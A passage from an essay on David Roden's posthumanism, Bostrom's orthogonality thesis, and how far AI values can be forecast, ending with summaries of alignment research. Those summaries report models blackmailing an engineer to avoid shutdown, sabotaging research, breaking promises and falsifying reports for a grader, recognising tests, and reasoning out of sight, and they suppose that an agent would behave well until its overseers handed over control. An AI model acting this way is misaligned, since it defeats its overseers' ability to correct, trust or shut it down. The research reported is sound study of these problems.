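The agent could still have plans, which Roden calls its Agenda. It would avoid changes that killed it or took away its power to change, but it would have to describe its other aims in physical terms, so it could not simply plan to become braver while remaining fond of its friends. Roden concludes that folk psychology would be useless to such agents, whether or not it was true of them. Someone with enough physical knowledge might still predict what they would do.

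### Editing out a memory of milk

Roden illustrates hyperplasticity with an agent that has unpleasant memories associated with the taste of milk. A human might need hours of therapy to get rid of them. The hyperplastic agent finds the groups of neurons involved and alters the connections between them, so that remembering milk no longer activates those memories.

To do this, the agent has to know which neurons underlie those memories, which seems to require the mapping between mind and body that the argument rules out. Roden could reply that the agent needs only a local correlation. The agent could remember the taste of milk, observe which neurons became active, and conclude that they were involved in this memory at this time. Anomalous monism allows this because it rules out only strict laws connecting mental and physical descriptions.

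This explains how the agent finds the memory, but not why it makes the change. It cuts the connection because it expects to stop having unpleasant memories when it thinks of milk. It is predicting how a physical change will affect its mind, which according to Roden it cannot do reliably. Either it can make this prediction, in which case rough generalisations are enough for at least some self-changes, or it has no reason to expect the operation to work.

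If Roden says that the agent merely wants one group of neurons to stop activating another, the example no longer explains why it wants this, since its reason was that it disliked the memories. He could argue more plausibly that the agent can predict the immediate effect but not all the other effects. For instance, it might lose the memory of a friend who was there, or forget that milk makes it ill. This danger is real, but it is a much smaller problem than being unable to plan in psychological terms at all.

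### Rough generalisations, copies and protected goals

The milk example raises a wider problem for premises 3 and 4. People predict that coffee will keep a friend awake without a strict law linking caffeine to wakefulness. Roden accepts that such generalisations work for humans, but thinks they fail for an agent that can change completely. Yet an agent that can change any part of itself need not change everything at once. It could make one small change, check the result and then decide whether to continue. We can predict what a friend will think tomorrow even though the friend might have a stroke, and in the same way, the possibility that the agent will delete a belief does not by itself make that belief unpredictable.

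Roden's best reply is that small changes add up. After a million of them, the agent might have a design that none of its early generalisations fit, and it might also have altered the part of itself that checked the results. Anomalous monism implies that the agent could not rely instead on a strict law covering every possible design. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that change themselves quickly and extensively.

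An agent could also test a change on a copy of itself. If the copy started in the same physical state and surroundings, the change would affect both in the same way, apart from chance. As Roden granted in 2018, mental life depends on the body's physical state. If it depends on the surroundings too, the original would come to have the same beliefs and desires as the copy. The agent could learn what these would be without any psychophysical law, much as someone can discover what happens to an R pentomino by running the Game of Life.

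The agent would still have to interpret its copy. This should be no harder than understanding itself if the change is small, but after a very large change the copy might be as strange to the agent as a hyperplastic agent would be to us. The agent might then learn only about the copy's behaviour by watching it. An agent that cared about its future values could refuse to make changes whose results it could not understand.

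It could also leave its goals alone, as Omohundro predicted. A chess-playing machine that stored its goal in a separate component could improve its memory and hardware without touching that component. Roden could reply that an agent's values may not be located in one place. If the machine changed its concept of a chess game, the same stored instruction might make it do something different. Omohundro thought that early systems might have goals buried in complicated code but would tend to make them explicit, and Roden's argument does not show that they would fail.

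Reductionists reject premise 1 because they think psychology can be explained in physical terms, so an agent that knew enough could work out what it would believe after a change. Roden mentions John Bickle, who defends a form of reduction that does not need laws pairing each mental state with a physical one. Roden does not try to refute this view. His conclusions depend on the assumption that Davidson's account is right or can be repaired. His best reply is that other views of the mind would give the same result if they treated belief as a matter of norms that facts about behaviour do not settle, but reductionists dispute that belief is like this.

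Some followers of Davidson would accept premise 1 but deny that a hyperplastic agent is possible, arguing that a being nobody could interpret would have no beliefs and so would not be an agent. Roden's criticism that Davidson leaves the interpreter unexplained is meant to block this reply, but Roden then needs some other account of agency.

In 2018 Roden called hyperplasticity an "ideal limit" and said he had introduced it as "salutary not demonstrative". He meant it to show that our ideas of agency may be too parochial, not to prove that such agents could exist. Its value as a warning depends on how close a real agent could come to the limit, since an agent that changed itself a little faster than humans do might be only a little harder to predict.

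### Could humans ever understand posthumans?

In 2012 Roden denied that posthumans would be uninterpretable in principle. In 2015 he concluded that hyperplastic agents would be "radically uninterpretable". These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different things. Radical interpretation is Davidson's term for working out from scratch what a speaker means and believes. Roden concluded in 2015 that it would fail with hyperplastic agents, and that we could not understand them without abandoning the concepts we use to understand ourselves. He does not rule out understanding them through other concepts.

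The interfaces and mixed forms of thought he imagined in 2012 might supply them. Roden can therefore consistently hold that humans who relied only on folk psychology could not interpret a hyperplastic agent, but that humans or their descendants who learned to think differently might. The later argument also does not apply to all posthumans, since many of them might change themselves no more easily than we do.

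The reasons he gives are harder to reconcile. The 2012 denial rests on his rejection of a fixed human essence, but the barrier he described in 2015 comes from the way belief and desire relate to physical states. That barrier would affect any interpreter who used those concepts, including a hyperplastic agent trying to understand itself. If the later argument is right, something other than human nature can limit interpretation, so rejecting human essences is not enough to show that posthumans are intelligible in principle. Roden can keep both conclusions, but he needs a better argument for the earlier one.

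## What follows for ethics and for advanced AI

Roden's ethics depends on his earlier conclusions that nobody can predict what posthumans will value, but that people might come to understand posthumans once they exist. Both conclusions also matter to AI developers, who want to give their systems lasting values.

### The posthuman impasse

In 2012 Roden described two policies that people could adopt towards posthumans. People could "account" for posthumans by judging the ethical consequences of helping to create them, or "discount" them by considering only how a technology will affect humans and their modestly enhanced descendants. Discounting seems irresponsible, because human technology would have led to the posthumans and the outcome could be anything from wonderful to the extinction of humanity. But accounting may be impossible if posthumans are too different for humans to judge. Roden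 calls this double bind the posthuman impasse.

Roden's example comes from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which a system called Economics 2.0 replaces human society. Software agents trade too fast for anyone with a continuous personal consciousness to keep up, and inhabited planets become raw material for more productive uses. Readers know this is dreadful because Stross presents it that way, but Roden thinks people who met real posthumans could not simply assume that a world with posthumans and no humans would be worse than one with humans and no posthumans.

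Familiar moral theories might not settle the question. Liberals, for instance, value a person's ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. Roden draws on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's suggestion that the human sense of self depends on having senses and limbs joined in one body. A swarm of mobile processors might have experiences without any sense of self. If it did not regard itself as having a life that could go well or badly, we could not use a theory based on personal autonomy to decide how to treat it.

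### Making posthumans in order to judge them

Roden's way out has five steps:

1. People have a duty to evaluate the posthumans that their technology might create.
2. Nobody can predict the morally important features of posthumans before a disconnection.
3. Posthumans are not uninterpretable in principle, so people may be able to evaluate them afterwards.
4. People therefore have an interest in bringing about the circumstances in which they could evaluate posthumans.
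5. They therefore have an interest in making posthumans, or in becoming posthuman if that would help them to understand.

Roden went further in his 2011 abstract. He preferred becoming posthuman to watching others do it, because people who changed themselves might be able to shape posthuman life. He concluded that speculative posthumanism implies "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration".

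The move from the first step to the fourth is doubtful. A chemist has a duty to find out whether a new compound is poisonous before she sells it, but she can meet that duty by not selling it. Similarly, people who never made posthumans would have none to evaluate. Roden therefore needs to show that people cannot reliably avoid making them. In *Posthuman Life*, as Kasper Raus summarises it in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that new techniques speed up the development of others in unexpected fields, so nobody controls where technology as a whole is going. But if posthumans may arrive whatever anyone decides, people have a reason to prepare for them, though not obviously a reason to make them sooner.

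### The precautionary principle

Because some disconnections could be very bad for humans, Roden considers the precautionary principle. Every version of the principle puts a heavier burden of proof on people who want to do something that might cause extensive harm than on people who oppose it. People who wanted a disconnection would have to show that it would not go very wrong, and on Roden's view nobody could show this beforehand. The principle therefore seems to make it wrong to create posthumans, even in order to evaluate them.

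Roden answers with a dilemma. A strict version of the precautionary principle would forbid any technology whose long-term effects were uncertain. This would rule out almost every decision about technology, including the decision to give one up, since people depend on technical systems and abandoning them could also be disastrous. A moderate version would require some evidence of harm before anyone had to take precautions. But nobody would have evidence about a disconnection until the technology was almost ready to cause one. People who accept the moderate version must therefore develop the technology far enough to recognise the danger, so Roden concludes that this version is compatible with trying to create posthumans.

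This overlooks intermediate versions. People could take special care when a harm might be catastrophic and irreversible, and a safer course would give them most of the benefit. That rule would not forbid all technology, because abandoning technology might be catastrophic too. It could forbid releasing an independent agent but allow researchers to study one that relied on them for power and repairs. Roden's argument only requires people to get far enough to see the danger, and they could stop there.

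People might not notice the point of disconnection until they had passed it. Raus compares this to crossing a bridge and realising it only on the far side. By then it could be too late to go back, because the agent would no longer need people and might have copied itself. Roden's proposal would then give people knowledge when they could no longer act on it. A slow or partial disconnection would leave more time, but nobody can count on getting one.

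In 2011 Roden also argued that precaution makes sense only when people know what the worst case is, and that they cannot know this about posthumans. But they know that extinction would be terrible for humans, whatever posthumans valued. He could reply that this is the worst case only from a human point of view. In a passage that Raus quotes from the book, Roden suggests that an apparent moral danger "could be an opportunity to explore morally considerable states of being". Perhaps it could, but the fact that nobody can measure this possible good does not mean that it cancels the loss to humans.

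### Who would be judging?

By 2018 Roden had found another problem with his own solution. People who became posthuman in order to evaluate the change would evaluate it with minds that the change had altered. A woman might know that a drug would make her love solitude and be glad she took it. Her gladness would be an effect of the drug, so her friends could not treat it as independent evidence that they should take it too. Similarly, posthumans' approval of being posthuman would not be independent evidence that others should become posthuman.

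The problem also affects collective decisions. A vote on disconnection requires a way to decide who can vote, but a disconnection might create new agents and change the existing voters. Roden concludes that people cannot deliberate about becoming posthuman without pre-empting the result, and that disconnection cannot be a matter of ordinary state politics.

The second conclusion is too strong. Parliaments already pass laws that change who will vote later, such as those on immigration and the voting age. People could also demand that a change satisfy those affected both before and after it, which would at least exclude changes that only the altered people liked. But they could not have a judge who is unaffected by the choice. This problem counts most heavily against Roden's 2011 preference for becoming posthuman, because unaltered witnesses would at least keep their original values.

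### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Forecasting the values of advanced AI is a more practical version of the problem. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An extremely intelligent machine could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

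He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns what is possible, and does not imply that every goal is equally likely.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is morally right and be moved to do it. Bostrom replies that this could be true of a fully rational agent without being true of every intelligent one. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still plan brilliantly. A machine might likewise plan very well but lack something else it needed to respond to moral facts. If Bostrom is right, we can't infer from an AI's intelligence that it will be kind.

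Bostrom suggests three ways to predict a superintelligent AI's motives. If its designers can give it a stable goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If they make it by copying a person's brain, it may inherit that person's motives, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. And whatever its final goals are, it will probably have reasons to survive, keep those goals, think better, improve its technology and acquire resources, since these usually help an agent achieve more. Bostrom adds that we could still predict little about its specific actions, because it might find methods that people had never considered.

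Bostrom allows for an intelligent system with no clear equivalent of human beliefs and desires, though he assumes that it would still pursue some goal. Roden goes further because his posthuman may have nothing that we would call a goal. His hyperplastic agent still has aims, but it would have to describe most of them in physical terms, so the difference between the two accounts is smaller than it looks. A sand-counting machine might fit both accounts, which differ over whether words such as "want" and "value" would help anyone predict what the agent did.

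Roden's arguments least weaken predictions about which means an agent would find useful, since almost any agent outside the Wide Human would need energy and materials. These predictions are also the least informative about values, because a benevolent agent and a sand-counter would both need those resources. Predictions based on an agent's design or inheritance tell us more about its values but are less secure, because they rely on rough generalisations from earlier minds or machines. On Roden's argument from Davidson, these generalisations may fail once the basic design changes.

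### Applying the argument to current models

Roden's remark that AI had not disconnected dates from 2012. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2023 talk called "The End of Agency", but the arguments discussed here date from 2011 to 2018, before today's language models. Applying those arguments to these models is an inference from his work.

Current language models still belong to the Wide Human, because they depend on people for power, chips and training, and they are not hyperplastic. They also have a kind of inheritance that Bostrom did not discuss, because they first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. These conditions make their values easier to predict, so failing to predict them would suggest that the values of more independent systems will be even harder to predict.

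### What a model inherits from human writing

Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one, a model about to be shut down had the chance to blackmail an engineer over an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced most of this behaviour to training that had taught the models to behave well mainly in conversations, whereas the tests had them act on their own with software tools. The researchers think the models fell back on what they had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

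If that explanation is right, human writing passes on people's fears about AI as well as their values, and a model may act out those fears.

The researchers then compared several ways of changing the behaviour. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful option in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

- Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation reduced the rate from 22% to 15%.
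- When the responses in the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.
- A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised *users* about their ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well. It contained about 3 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process, whereas the first set contained about 30 million.

The advice dataset is the most relevant to forecasting, because it did not resemble the tests. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated check for bad behaviour, whereas training on near-copies of the tests had raised test scores without a similar improvement elsewhere. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Such improvements lasted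 through later reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores.

People can therefore shape a model's values, or at least its conduct, in situations they did not train it for. The researchers were less successful at predicting how training would do this. Several results surprised them, and they found the best methods by trying many datasets. Roden would expect them to need to experiment, but the models they studied still depended on people. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that they do not know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable.

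A later assessment from the same company, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), was less encouraging. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team, which studies the internal workings of models, now also aims to predict how training will affect their alignment. He reported growing concern that researchers will learn less from a model's written reasoning, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Studying a model's internal states may help, but researchers might have to work out what those states mean again for each new design.

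### Good behaviour for the sake of a grader

A model can also behave well for a reason that will not last. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what the model does. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model whose goal is to do what they want will act the same as a model whose only goal is a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart.

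They made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents with opposite messages. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The measure was a simple difference:

grader gap = (rate of promise-breaking when the grader favours finishing the task) − (rate when the grader favours honesty)

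Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time under the first belief and 24% under the second, a gap of 16 percentage points. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, a gap of 78 points. Other tests used harmless differences in coding style, and the model's tendency to side with the grader again rose during training. As a check, the researchers measured a different model that others had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account, adds that the o3 result recurred in a second honesty test, involving falsified reports.

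The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model would receive.

Still, the result exposes a weakness in testing possible posthumans while they depend on people. A model that behaves honestly because it expects a grader to reward honesty could pass every test yet have no reason to stay honest once independent. The two-copy method partly addresses this problem because it measures how a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader. But Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such tests and choose what they think the examiners want.

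### Forecasting which traits will spread

Some researchers are trying to explain why training makes certain traits more common. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that training puts on a trait. They tested it on several models and forms of reinforcement learning.

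*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simple example of such a pressure. The researchers trained a small artificial system whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. They also gave the actions a trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany high quality and rarer when it tended to accompany low quality. The Price equation, which biologists use to relate changes in a trait to its association with reproductive success, closely matched both changes.

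This partly answers Roden, because researchers can sometimes predict which way a trait will move before they run the process. However, they have to know which trait to measure, and it has to be present already. In the same experiment, a trait that none of the available actions displayed could not spread. The method is therefore suited to tracking traits that people can already describe, such as dishonesty or a concern for reward. Researchers cannot use it to anticipate the kind of value Roden has in mind, for which people have no concept.

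The framework also leads Van der Weij and colleagues to expect that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, will favour reward-seeking, because it favours strategies that work in many environments. Working out what the grader will reward is useful in all of them, unlike a trick for passing one kind of coding test. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy mathematical model. But variety may have mixed effects, since Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training improved behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

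### From dependent models to independent ones

None of these studies tested a disconnected agent. The models ran on hardware that people maintained, and their developers could retrain them or switch them off. A disconnected agent might have no grader and could choose its own further training, and both differences bear directly on its values.

Whether an advanced AI's values stayed continuous with human ones would depend partly on why it had behaved well before. If it cared about honesty for its own sake, then by Bostrom's argument it would have a reason to protect that value when it changed itself. If it had cared only about its score, it might try to take control of the scoring, as Højmark and colleagues point out. Even an agent that meant to keep its values could lose them through many small changes.

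Since disconnection can happen by degrees, developers could hand over control gradually. They might let a system manage its own power supply before letting it repair its hardware or train its successor, and check at each stage whether its behaviour had changed. They would have to choose stages that still let them take back control, but a system that understood this would have a reason to behave well until the last stage.
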